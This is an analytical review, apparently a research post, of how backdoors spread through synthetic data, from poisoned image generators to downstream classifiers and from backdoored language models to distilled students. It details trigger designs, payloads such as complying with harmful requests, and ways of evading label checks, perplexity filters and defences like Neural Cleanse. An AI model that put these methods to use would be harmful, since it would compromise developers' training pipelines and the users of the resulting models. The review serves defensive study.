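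The backdoored classifiers scored between 94.1% and 94.6% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 93.8% for one trained only on clean photographs, so their accuracy would have satisfied a user. The backdoored generators' FID was also close to the clean generator's, at 8.99 to 9.47 against 9.03. The inception score, which is higher when an image network recognises pictures confidently and sorts them into many different classes, rose from 10.03 for the clean generator to 16.01 for the one trained on SIG with the whole class marked. Lu and colleagues describe the scores as close to the clean model's, but a jump of that size is odd. A user would be mistaken to take it for an improvement.

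### Why fine patterns disappear

In Stable Diffusion and similar generators, an autoencoder first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model learns to produce such grids, and a decoder turns them back into pictures. The compression keeps shapes, colours and coarse texture but loses much of the variation from one pixel to the next. A faint, noise-like trigger lies in that variation, so it is less likely to survive than stripes several pixels wide.

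Denoising removes fine patterns too. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. Suppose each training picture is $x_i+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the trigger. The network's estimate from a noisy picture $x_t$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i+\delta_i \mid x_t] = \mathbb{E}[x_i\mid x_t] + \mathbb{E}[\delta_i\mid x_t].$$

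If the pattern differs from picture to picture, the second term is close to zero while there is still a lot of noise, and the network has to generate the pattern in the last few steps, but if every picture has the same pattern, the second term is that pattern from the start. This may be why U-COMBAT got through the generator a little better than COMBAT. But Narcissus also uses a single pattern and lost more than either, so the pattern seems to need to be coarse as well as constant.

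The CIFAR-10 generator worked directly on pixels, so compression cannot explain why attacks weakened there. Lu and colleagues also trained a generator with an autoencoder on larger photographs and tested ten-class classifiers. In this test, even SIG weakened, from 75.6% to 66.8%, and U-COMBAT fell from 74.5% to 51.6%.

### Adding the mark to a public generator

Training that larger generator took 393 hours of processor time, whereas fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ten classes took one hour, so an attacker would much prefer to fine-tune. Lu and colleagues tried the obvious method, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on pictures of golf balls marked with COMBAT, but it failed. The resulting classifier had an ASR of 2.5%, and the generator's pictures were clearly worse by FID.

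Part of the problem was that the mark also appeared in pictures of other things. A mark that appears on golf balls, churches and trucks doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. If it were on every picture in all ten classes, the probability of "golf ball" given the mark would be one in ten, the same as if the classifier ignored the mark. The researchers therefore kept training on normal pictures of the other classes. They also redesigned the trigger, training it to keep fooling a classifier after blurring and averaging it into a single pattern. Finally, they added a loss penalty when the generator processed marked and unmarked golf balls too similarly, either early or late in denoising.

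| Fine-tuning method | ASR of the classifier | FID of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Marked golf balls only | 2.5% | 79.21 |
| Full method without training on other classes | 0.2% | 73.53 |
| Full method without the redesigned trigger | 26.4% | 25.55 |
| Full method without the penalty | 38.7% | 24.88 |
| Full method | 46.5% | 24.84 |

Training on the other classes made the greatest difference, and the two other changes achieved nothing without it. With SIG as the trigger, the full method reached 63.7%.

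These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works with fine-tuning. An appendix states that the researchers tested the fine-tuned versions with "slightly stronger" triggers than they had planted. For COMBAT, the test trigger was two and a half times as strong. They used the original strength to test the classifiers that learned from the generator trained from scratch. The small gap between 51.6% and 46.5% for U-COMBAT therefore probably understates how much less effective the attack is when the attacker fine-tunes a generator instead of training one from scratch.

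### Two attempts to clean the classifier

A user who suspects the finished classifier can examine it without knowing where its backdoor came from. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut to one label. For each label $y$ it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $M$, which determines where the pattern covers the picture, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(F((1-M)\odot x + M\odot\Delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|_1 ,$$

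where $F$ is the classifier, $\ell$ its loss and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term asks that the pattern turn any picture into a $y$, and the second that it cover as little as possible. A label with a backdoor should need an unusually small mask. The method expresses how far each mask's size is from the median as an anomaly index, and flags the classifier if the index exceeds 2.

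Fine-Pruning (2018) instead runs clean pictures through the classifier and removes the neurons that respond least, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger.

Neither Neural Cleanse nor Fine-Pruning worked on the classifiers trained with the fine-tuned generators. Neural Cleanse flagged neither the SIG nor the U-COMBAT classifier, and the U-COMBAT classifier looked even less anomalous than one poisoned directly with COMBAT. This is unsurprising, since both patterns cover the whole picture and Neural Cleanse looks for small ones. With Fine-Pruning, Lu and colleagues could not produce a classifier that was both accurate and free of the backdoor, however many neurons they removed. Because the marked pictures had correct labels, the same neurons may well recognise both golf balls and the mark. Both defences are old, though, and the researchers did not try to find the marked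 pictures before training, when a user has the most evidence to examine.

### When the generator multiplies the trigger

So far the generator has mostly weakened the attack. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, found the opposite effect, which they call trigger amplification. They poisoned a set of captioned photographs as in *BadNets*, by putting a mark on some pictures from various classes and captioning those pictures as garbage trucks. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the set in the ordinary way and prompted it for 1,000 pictures of garbage trucks. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 73.4% of the generated pictures contained the mark. Most of these showed something other than a garbage truck, but 19.4% of all the generated pictures showed a garbage truck with the mark, a combination that did not appear in the training data.

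The comparison between 10% and 73.4% exaggerates the effect, because all the poisoned pictures shared one caption. If the attacker poisons a share $p$ of the $N_o$ pictures from other classes, and the target class has $N_t$ pictures of its own, the marked share among pictures with the target caption is

$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_o}{p\,N_o + N_t}.$$

With ten equal-sized classes and $p$ at 10%, this is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The same formula gives the table's figures for the other settings, including a second set of photographs with 15 classes.

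| Photographs | Poisoned share of other classes | Marked share of training pictures with target caption | Marked share of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 5% | 31% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 10% | 47% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 (15 classes) | 5% | 41% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 (15 classes) | 10% | 58% | 94.0% |

The generator amplified the mark by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow the prompt more closely, strengthened the effect. Pan and colleagues also saw amplification with clean-label data, where no generated picture contradicted its caption.

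Pan and colleagues measured something different from Lu and colleagues, which may be why their result seems to conflict with the losses that Lu and colleagues saw when they marked half a class. Pan and colleagues counted pictures in which a detector found the mark, and their simplest mark was a high-contrast square a tenth the size of the picture. Lu and colleagues measured whether a classifier learned a much fainter pattern. A generator could put a pattern on more pictures than it should and still draw it too poorly to be useful to the attacker.

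In the experiments where Pan and colleagues discovered amplification, it did not help the attacker. They trained classifiers on the poisoned ImageNette photographs and on pictures from the poisoned generator. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR was 87.1% with the photographs and 0.7% with the generated pictures. At 5%, it was 99.4% and 55.6%. They explain that at low poisoning rates, most of the marked pictures from the generator show actual garbage trucks, so they lack the false labels that made the original data dangerous. A classifier can recognize an obvious garbage truck without the small square, so it is less likely to learn the square. The clean-label attack of Lu and colleagues works with only correct labels, but it uses triggers designed for that purpose and marks every picture in the class.

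Pan and colleagues suggest that a user could deliberately pass suspect data through a generator to clean it. But on Caltech15, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell sharply, from almost 100% to about 90%, and with a fainter mark at a 5% poisoning rate the attack success rate was still 64.8%. The approach looks more useful for detection, because three existing detectors of poisoned data worked better on the generated pictures than on the originals in every setting, though sometimes by very little. In the best case, the probability that the detector ranked a marked picture as more suspicious than an unmarked one rose from 87% to 99%.

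### Generators that put the wrong object under the label

An attacker needs far fewer pictures to plant a backdoor in a classifier if the pictures are wrongly labelled, but users check labels. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) presents Eidolon, an attack meant to get past such checks and infect every classifier whose owner uses the generator.

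In Eidolon, the trigger is a word that users might type by accident, such as a common misspelling of the class name, or one that often occurs in captions of that class and rarely elsewhere. If a request for a cat contains the trigger, the generator draws a dog with a patch of computed noise on it, and the user labels the picture "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the patch with "cat". The attacker also designs the patch so that a general-purpose image model, which a user might run to check labels, classifies the picture as a cat.

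Al Nahian and colleagues propose four tests that a generator has to pass to spread a backdoor this widely. According to a PaperNotes summary of *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic*, the generator must produce good training data without the trigger word and reliably produce the patch and the wrong object with it. The marked pictures must pass a label check, and classifiers trained on them in the normal way must acquire the backdoor without the attacker's help. The summary also lists earlier attacks that failed the last test. With the patch backdoor of Zhai and colleagues, for instance, only 12.9% of triggered pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 99.7% for Eidolon. Those earlier attacks aimed to spoil the picture the user had asked for, so failing to infect a classifier doesn't mean they failed at their own goal.

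Al Nahian and colleagues used a separate image model, BLIP, to check whether each marked picture contained the object on its label. BLIP accepted 97.2% of them, but only 0.5% when they used a plain patch and 0.6% when they computed the patch without allowing for the losses in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. A classifier trained on the few pictures that passed had an attack success rate of about 3%. A simple label check would thus have defeated a less careful attacker. It would also have stopped most of the marked pictures from an attacker who computed the patch using a weaker image model, since only 34.8% of those passed.

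The backdoor spread across very different classifiers. The researchers tested twelve architectures, and seven had an ASR between 97% and 100% on CIFAR-10. According to the summary, the average was 94.4% on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, with 90.7% for a vision transformer. They had replaced objects from only nine classes, but the patch also worked on other classes. On CIFAR-100, the ASR over all hundred classes ranged from 69% to 91%. With Stable Diffusion 3, a more recent generator of a different design, they tested a single pair of classes and reached an ASR of 91.3%, though some pictures came out grainy. The trigger again leaked into ordinary pictures until they added a loss term to preserve normal output.

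*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trigger word with a pattern in the noise that the user's software draws at random. A large pattern would almost never occur by chance, so the paper uses one small enough that ordinary noise sometimes resembles it. With a pattern of 4 by 4 pixels, about 15% of the affected pictures of German traffic signs contained the payload, compared with only about 1% for 8 by 8 pixels. The attacker can therefore set the infection rate in advance by choosing the pattern's size. The payload appears in only one class, and the generator learns to respond to the pattern during a limited part of the denoising process. This can be an early or middle part, but the last steps come too late to change the picture.

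Aiken and colleagues tried three payloads, all with a small coloured square in the picture. The generator drew either a different class from the one requested, a class chosen at random, or the requested class. The researchers then trained classifiers entirely on the generated pictures. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with the standard thousand-step procedure, followed by the ASR with a faster one that users are more likely to choose.

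| Pictures | Clean training data | One wrong class | Any class | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% / 11.0% | 90.6% / 69.7% | 95.0% / 69.4% | 96.5% / 49.2% |
| German signs | 3.9% / 2.7% | 80.3% / 98.5% | 98.5% / 79.0% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
| North American signs | 2.5% / 0.7% | 100% / 53.8% | 86.9% / 96.5% | 64.4% / 28.6% |

On traffic signs, the attack with correct labels was clearly the weakest, but not for lack of marked pictures. For the North American signs, 11.7% of the pictures in the affected class had the square when the labels were correct, compared with 2.7% when the generator drew one wrong class. That 2.7% was enough for an ASR of 100%, although it amounts to only about 27 marked pictures in a dataset of 40,000 (1,000 in each of 40 classes). The faster procedure, which had almost eliminated the payload in one BadDiffusion setting, left a working backdoor in every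 case but changed its strength unpredictably.

One detector, Elijah, recovered a noise pattern that raised the payload rate in at least 13 of 15 attempts for the German signs and 11 of 15 for the North American ones, but in at most 6 of 15 for CIFAR-10.

### What has to go right for the attacker

All of these experiments use a lot of synthetic data, which made up half the training set in the main experiments of Lu and colleagues and all of it in those of Aiken and colleagues. Al Nahian and colleagues mixed 4,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-100 with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 generated pictures, and the ASR rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, but even the smallest of these training sets was more than half synthetic. If a company with a large collection of its own pictures adds only 5% generated ones, the poisoning rate is a tenth of that in the main experiments of Lu and colleagues, whose results do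 not show whether the backdoor would still work. People with few photographs have the most reason to use a generator, so they are the most exposed. In one test, Lu and colleagues combined 5 real pictures of each class with 800 generated ones. Accuracy rose by more than 10%, and the backdoor still worked.

For these attacks to work, the user also has to generate the right pictures. In the attack by Lu and colleagues, any request for a golf ball is enough, provided the user needs pictures of golf balls. Eidolon depends on the wording of the prompt. Its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.7% when the trigger word was in 5% of the prompts, and still 50.3% when it was in 0.5%. But people who generate thousands of training pictures often have a program insert class names into a fixed sentence, as Pan and colleagues did, and such a program doesn't make the spelling mistakes that would produce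 the trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues cite a rate of two to three misspellings per hundred words, but that rate covers all words, not just the name of one class.

Filtering for wrong labels does nothing against a clean-label attack. A user could instead look for the mark by averaging several hundred generated pictures of golf balls and comparing the result with an average of real ones. Differences between individual pictures shrink with the square root of the number averaged, or about 22-fold for 500 pictures, while a pattern that is the same in all of them stays at full strength. The attacker can't easily avoid this by varying the pattern, because a varying pattern is harder for the generator to learn. Lu and colleagues did not test this check. Cleaning pictures at run time is less attractive because it can also reduce accuracy. When Al Nahian and colleagues applied a purification defence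 to every picture before classification, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 18.7%, but accuracy fell from 85.6% to 52.6%.

Finally, a backdoored classifier does no harm until somebody shows it the trigger. The attacker doesn't know who has downloaded the generator or what they built with it, but can try the trigger on any service that accepts uploaded pictures and see how it responds. A coloured square could be a sticker on a real traffic sign, like the Post-it note in *BadNets*. The faint patterns of Lu and colleagues suit uploaded files better, because a camera might not pick them up. The attacker also has to gain something from the mistake, which is hard to imagine for golf balls but much easier for a classifier that decides which uploaded pictures a website may publish.

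## Synthetic text and distilled language models

Developers also collect questions, have an existing language model answer them, and train a new model on the answers. The golf-ball attack spread through a similar pipeline because ordinary prompts produced the mark, but most backdoors in language models need a trigger that the developer's questions don't contain. Without the trigger, the backdoored model answers normally, so the new model's training data contains no examples of the payload.

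### Prompts without the trigger

Suppose a share $q$ of the developer's prompts contains the trigger. The infection rate of the answers is then

$$\text{infection rate} = q\cdot\text{ASR} + (1-q)\cdot\text{FTR},$$

where ASR is the upstream attack success rate and FTR the false trigger rate. With a rare trigger and a low false trigger rate, the infection rate is close to zero even if the ASR is 100%.

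Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured this for five known backdoor attacks, each with three payloads: compliance with harmful requests, negative replies, and refusals. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models at a poisoning rate of 2%, then had each model answer other questions from the same collections. The upstream ASR was above 84% in 13 of the 15 combinations, but the infection rate never exceeded 0.45% and was zero in five.

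They also tried poisoning without a trigger, in which the attacker wants to change what the model says about a subject, such as a politician or a mathematical constant. The highest of the six infection rates was 1.10%, and the rest were at most 0.22%. These rates are low, although the paper's text puts them below 0.1%, which doesn't match its tables.

To find out why, the researchers searched more than 4.3 million questions from three public collections for ones related to the attacker's subject. In a general-purpose collection of 939,343 questions, 0.09% were related to one subject and 0.24% to another. The share was 0.23% in a collection of 160,800 questions used for safety training, and it rounded to zero in 3.2 million reasoning problems. Liang and colleagues conclude that the attacker would not gain by poisoning more of the upstream model's training data, even 40% of it, because the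 developer of the next model chooses the questions. The formula supports this as long as the false trigger rate stays low, since the first term cannot exceed $q$.

### Distillation on clean data

When a student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of just its text, the usual loss is

$$\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid w_{<n})\;\Big\|\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid w_{<n})\Big),$$

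where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers call this logit distillation, after the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. It might reveal a backdoor that never shows in the text.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether backdoors pass from teacher to student. They used six backdoored versions of Llama 2 as teachers, each with a trigger meant to make it comply with harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions, then gave each student 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger. The students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of the triggered requests. For three of the six, the trigger did not raise the rate, and for the others the increase was at most three percentage points. Words from the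 triggers occurred in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the teachers had an ASR of only 10% to 37%, which left little backdoor behavior for their students to learn. The sixth is more informative because its ASR was 93.3% and its student's was 2.0%. But that teacher also complied with 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, so a careful user might have rejected it before distillation.

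Results like these suggest that distillation could clean a suspect model. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites two proposals to do this, from 2020 and 2021. This defense assumes that the attacker did not plan for distillation. An attacker who did could make the payload appear without the trigger, or give the student some sign of the trigger in ordinary prompts.

### Payloads in answers to unrelated questions

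Liang and colleagues took the first approach with their Virus Infection Attack. The attacker inserts the payload into ordinary answers to ordinary questions, whereas most poisoned training examples pair a special question with the attacker's answer. In one example, a travel itinerary for Africa contains a sentence insulting a politician. The attacker places the payload after common phrases that can continue in many different ways, because a model learns an extra sentence most easily there. A language model can write linking text around the payload to make it less abrupt. The poisoned model then adds the sentence to answers on many subjects, so the developer's choice of questions no longer protects the next model.

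To spread a backdoor, the attacker inserts a whole poisoned example, including the trigger and the desired response, as a statement about how to answer. The upstream model then writes the trigger into its own answers, so the next model trains on the trigger even though the developer never typed it. The table shows the results for backdoors whose payload is a refusal. Each cell gives the upstream ASR followed by the infection rate.

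| Trigger | Ordinary poisoning | Virus Infection Attack | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 100% / 0.02% | 58.3% / 56.9% | 100% / 78.7% |
| Several words together | 99.5% / 0.40% | 27.5% / 64.2% | 99.0% / 64.6% |
| Any one of several words | 96.5% / 0.25% | 42.7% / 26.3% | 98.5% / 34.6% |
| A date | 54.0% / 0% | 47.5% / 61.8% | 69.5% / 66.4% |
| A topic | 98.5% / 0% | 53.5% / 61.2% | 100% / 62.0% |

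Across the three payloads, the infection rate exceeded 50% in 13 of 15 combinations. For refusals, the attack weakened the upstream backdoor in every case, since the model saw fewer direct examples of the trigger followed by the payload. Poisoning half the examples with the old method and half with the new one restored the upstream ASR, but Liang and colleagues say this does not guarantee a high ASR in the next model.

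The ASR of the backdoors for harmful requests apparently did not fall, at between 85.9% and 92.9%, but these figures may reflect the model's existing tendency to comply more than the effect of the backdoor. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 without safety training, which may have complied with many of these requests anyway. The paper gives no rate for the same requests without the trigger, and three quite different attacks had the same ASR, 85.86%, before the researchers changed anything.

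It is also unclear why the infection rates are so high. A model that had learned its data perfectly would insert the payload into about 2% of its answers, the same share as in training. The result somewhat resembles trigger amplification in image generators, where a mark appeared on more pictures than it should have. The infection rate also depended heavily on where the payload was placed. When the payload came at the very start of the answer, the rate was at most 1.3% for all three subjects tested. When it came at the very end, the rate was 78.0% and 73.4% for two of them, but 0.22% for the false mathematical fact.

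An infected answer doesn't always support the attacker's claim. The researchers print a generated answer that gives the false value for the constant $e$ and immediately adds that this is actually the value of π. That answer still counts toward the infection rate, although a model trained on it might learn the correction.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* reports in its abstract that the attack success rate in downstream models is comparable to that in the poisoned upstream models. A further test trained five generations of models, each on the previous generation's answers. The effect of ordinary poisoning faded after the first generation, while the effect of the paper's attack persisted through all five.

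### Filtering infected text

A sentence about a politician in the middle of a travel itinerary is improbable, so a filter could detect it by a sudden jump in perplexity. Liang and colleagues averaged perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and flagged any training example in which the average exceeded a threshold. With a window of three tokens, the filter caught 87.2% of the examples with payloads in random places. It caught 45.6% when the attacker chose the places by the method described above, and 29.2% when the attacker also added linking text. In each case it also flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

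The test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which makes the filter look more useful than it would be when poisoned examples are rare. Among 10,000 training examples with a poisoning rate of 2%, the filter would find about 58 of the 200 poisoned ones if the attacker used linking text, and it would wrongly flag about 1,330 of the 9,800 clean ones. Widening the window to seven tokens would reduce the false alarms to about 470, but the filter would then find only 23 poisoned examples.

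The developer of the next model can detect the attack more easily, because the answers are infected at a much higher rate than the original training data. Counting repeated strings would reveal a sentence that recurs in half the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, though Liang and colleagues did not test this. Varying the wording would make the message harder to detect, and they already used about three versions of each one. Linking text made the attack spread less in two of three cases. For the insult to the politician, it reduced the infection rate from 57.9% to 23.0%.

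### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues found a way to pass a backdoor from teacher to student through distillation while keeping the payload out of the generated text. They use a composite trigger made of words that are each common in the student's training prompts but rarely appear there together. The teacher therefore almost never produces the payload during distillation, but individual trigger words appear often and slightly change the teacher's output probabilities.

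A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this can be enough. Suppose the log-odds of the payload are −9 when a prompt contains none of the words, and each of three words adds 4. The payload then has these probabilities:

$$0\text{ words: }0.01\%,\qquad 1\text{ word: }0.7\%,\qquad 3\text{ words: }95\%.$$

A reader who samples the teacher's answers to prompts with one of the three trigger words will see normal text more than 99% of the time. But the word makes the payload about 50 times as likely, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn this increase. If the student learns each word's contribution separately, the contributions add up to produce the payload when all three words occur together. Real models don't add up evidence so neatly, but the experiments fit the general idea. The backdoor transferred better when more training prompts contained at least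 one trigger word, and most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one.

The attacker gives up some selectivity to achieve this. Zhai and colleagues trained their image generator to ignore prompts that contained only part of the trigger. De Muri and colleagues instead removed trigger words from the teacher's clean training examples, so the teacher never learned to treat a single trigger word as harmless.

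An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was distilled into a 3-billion-parameter student. The attacker had to guess which public dataset the user would choose, or prepare for several at once. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful requests the student complied with, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Datasets the attacker prepared for | Student trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | Student trained on real conversations (ShareGPT) | Student trained on coding tasks (CodeAlpaca) |
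|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9% / 23.9% | 2.2% / 7.8% | 2.3% / 8.9% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 2.2% / 13.8% | 4.2% / 37.7% | 3.2% / 11.8% |
| Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca | 2.6% / 16.9% | 6.4% / 59.9% | 9.0% / 36.9% |

The highest ASR in the table is 59.9%, compared with 98.7% for that student's teacher. The lowest figures come from cases where the attacker prepared only for Alpaca and the user chose another dataset. In those cases, the trigger raised compliance from about 2% to 8% or 9%. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 9% of such requests without any trigger, because distillation itself weakens a model's refusals, so the backdoor would have given the attacker little advantage.

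The same problem affects the tests with other models. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of triggered requests but also with 45.3% of requests without the trigger, so the first figure alone overstates how much of the backdoor transferred. A Mistral student distilled from a Llama teacher complied with about 21% of requests with or without the trigger. Distillation made both students less safe in general, and the Mistral student shows no sign of a backdoor.

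A payload that models don't produce by accident gives a clearer result. De Muri and colleagues trained another set of teachers to answer in French when the trigger was present. The backdoor passed through the Llama teacher's probabilities to the Mistral student, even though the two models came from different families and companies. The student answered in French for 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of others.

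The attack assumes that the attacker can train the teacher freely and knows roughly what data the user will choose. Both are plausible for a publisher of open-weight models, since many people distil on a few well-known datasets. The attack's success also depends on how the user trains the student. In one set of runs with the same teacher, more aggressive training raised the student's ASR from 23.9% to 78.9%, but its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 0.60 to 0.38, so few users would keep that student.

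### Text alone and text with probabilities

If the transfer depends on probabilities that do not appear in the text, a student that sees only the text should not acquire the backdoor. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present, then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions that did not come with the refusals. Some students trained on the text of the teacher's answers, and others learned to match its probabilities. The table gives the share of triggered requests that the students refused.

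| Student | Text, trigger of common words | Probabilities, trigger of common words | Probabilities, one rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 69.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0% | 56.5% | 17.0% |

The teachers refused between 98.5% and 100% of triggered requests. Students trained only on text refused an average of 1.7% across four triggers and two kinds of training text, slightly less than the 2.2% they refused before distillation. Two of these students were the same size as their teachers, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap between students and teachers.

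The last column conflicts with the earlier finding that rare triggers don't survive distillation. With the larger Gemma student, three rare triggers produced refusal rates between 41.5% and 46.0%. This may be because the teachers' backdoors were much stronger than most of those De Muri and colleagues tested. The payload may also matter, since models can already refuse, whereas a safety-trained model has to unlearn a refusal before it complies with a harmful request. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on logit distillation to remove even a simple backdoor.

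They also found that the usual way of measuring the ASR would have missed the backdoor in the students. The teachers reproduced the attacker's fixed refusal sentence almost word for word, but the students worded their refusals differently. Searching for the exact sentence gave an ASR of 0% for every student, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests according to a language model judge. The judge agreed with human readers on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

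### Traits that spread without a trigger

Text generated by a teacher model can pass some of the teacher's traits to a student even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference and even made cat puns. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and researchers also found it in open-weight Qwen and Gemma models.

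According to Mansurov and colleagues, the effect survived filtering of the data but required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A linear approximation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's extra training change its weights by $\Delta$. On any given set of prompts, the teacher's scores then differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's scores, its weights change by

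$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student's weights never move away from the teacher's and usually move towards them, whatever the prompts are about. A step towards a teacher with a preference for cats can give the student that preference too. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the same step isn't guaranteed to bring it closer to the teacher.

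The formula also shows why a backdoor is harder to pass on this way. An attacker trains the teacher to behave like the clean model on ordinary prompts, so $J\Delta$ is close to zero on the prompts a developer uses, and the student barely changes. A general trait such as a preference affects the teacher's scores on many prompts, so $J\Delta$ is larger. The argument covers only one small step with full access to the scores, but Mansurov and colleagues give a similar explanation in words.

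Besides the backdoored teachers, the experiment included teachers trained on questions from science tests and distilled through number sequences. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the smallest Qwen student scored 56.3% after training on numbers from such a teacher, compared with 47.4% after training on numbers from a teacher without the extra science training. On GPQA, a harder test, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, or three of the 198 questions. None of the students trained on number sequences as text acquired the refusal backdoor.

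The result on ARC-Challenge is surprising because this student had 0.6 billion parameters and its teacher 1.7 billion, so they did not share starting weights. If repeated runs confirm it, general traits may spread further than Cloud and colleagues found. Explanations of the effect differ. Mansurov and colleagues cite one study that traces it to a few tokens on which models diverge and another that traces it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of new weights and trains only those.

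A user can find a general trait without knowing any trigger by asking the student about the relevant subject or comparing its answers with those of a clean model. Filtering the training text for mentions of the trait would not help because the text contains none.

### Students that learn the backdoor by themselves

In the experiments with clean prompts, any backdoor in the student must have come from the teacher. But prompts often come from public sources, and an attacker who has published a backdoored teacher may also have planted prompts containing the trigger there. The teacher then answers those prompts with the payload, and the student trains on those prompts and answers. Sumit and colleagues studied whether the student in this case inherits the teacher's backdoor or learns a new one from the poisoned examples.

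The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the payload was a fixed refusal of an ordinary request. They distilled teachers with 3 or 4 billion parameters into students with 0.5 or 1 billion, using 3,000 prompts. Of these, 150 contained the trigger, either at the end or in a random place. They then tested every model on 120 instructions with the trigger, with each of six other two-letter strings, and with nothing added. The other strings serve as controls, because a model that refuses whenever it sees an odd string has not really learned the trigger. Selectivity is the refusal rate $A$ with the trigger minus the average of the refusal rates $C_j$ with the controls:

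$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j .$$

For comparison, additional students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. Their training data paired each triggered prompt with the attacker's refusal and the remaining prompts with human-written answers. The table gives refusal rates with the trigger and with the controls, and selectivity in percentage points.

| Model family and position of trigger | Teacher: trigger / controls | Distilled student: trigger / controls | Selectivity of distilled student | Selectivity without a teacher |
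|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, at the end | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, at the end | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, at the end | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% | 80.5 | 77.1 |

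With the trigger at the end, the distilled Llama student had an ASR of 96.9%, but a student trained without any teacher had an ASR almost as high, so the 150 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor. The distilled student also learned a narrower behavior than its teacher, which refused 70.6% of the time on strings unrelated to the trigger. A high ASR in a student therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor came from the teacher or the poisoned examples, and a developer who replaced the teacher but kept those examples would probably get the backdoor again.

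Qwen's student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher to learn the trigger at the end. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's text. Students trained on the teacher's answers without its probabilities refused 62% of triggered requests, compared with about 10% without a teacher and 95% with full distillation. The poisoned answers were the same with and without the teacher, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a small student learns another model's style more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

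These figures count only replies that begin with the attacker's exact sentence. The same method failed to detect transfer in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues. Here the students did see the sentence in training, and many reproduced it, but the count may still miss refusals worded differently.

The position of the trigger can also mislead an auditor. Three Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end also responded when it was inside the instruction, in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases. Their students responded in only 10% to 14% of cases when the trigger was inside the instruction, but in 85% to 88% when it was at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger only inside the instruction would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with controls and with the trigger in several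 positions, and training a student without the teacher for comparison.

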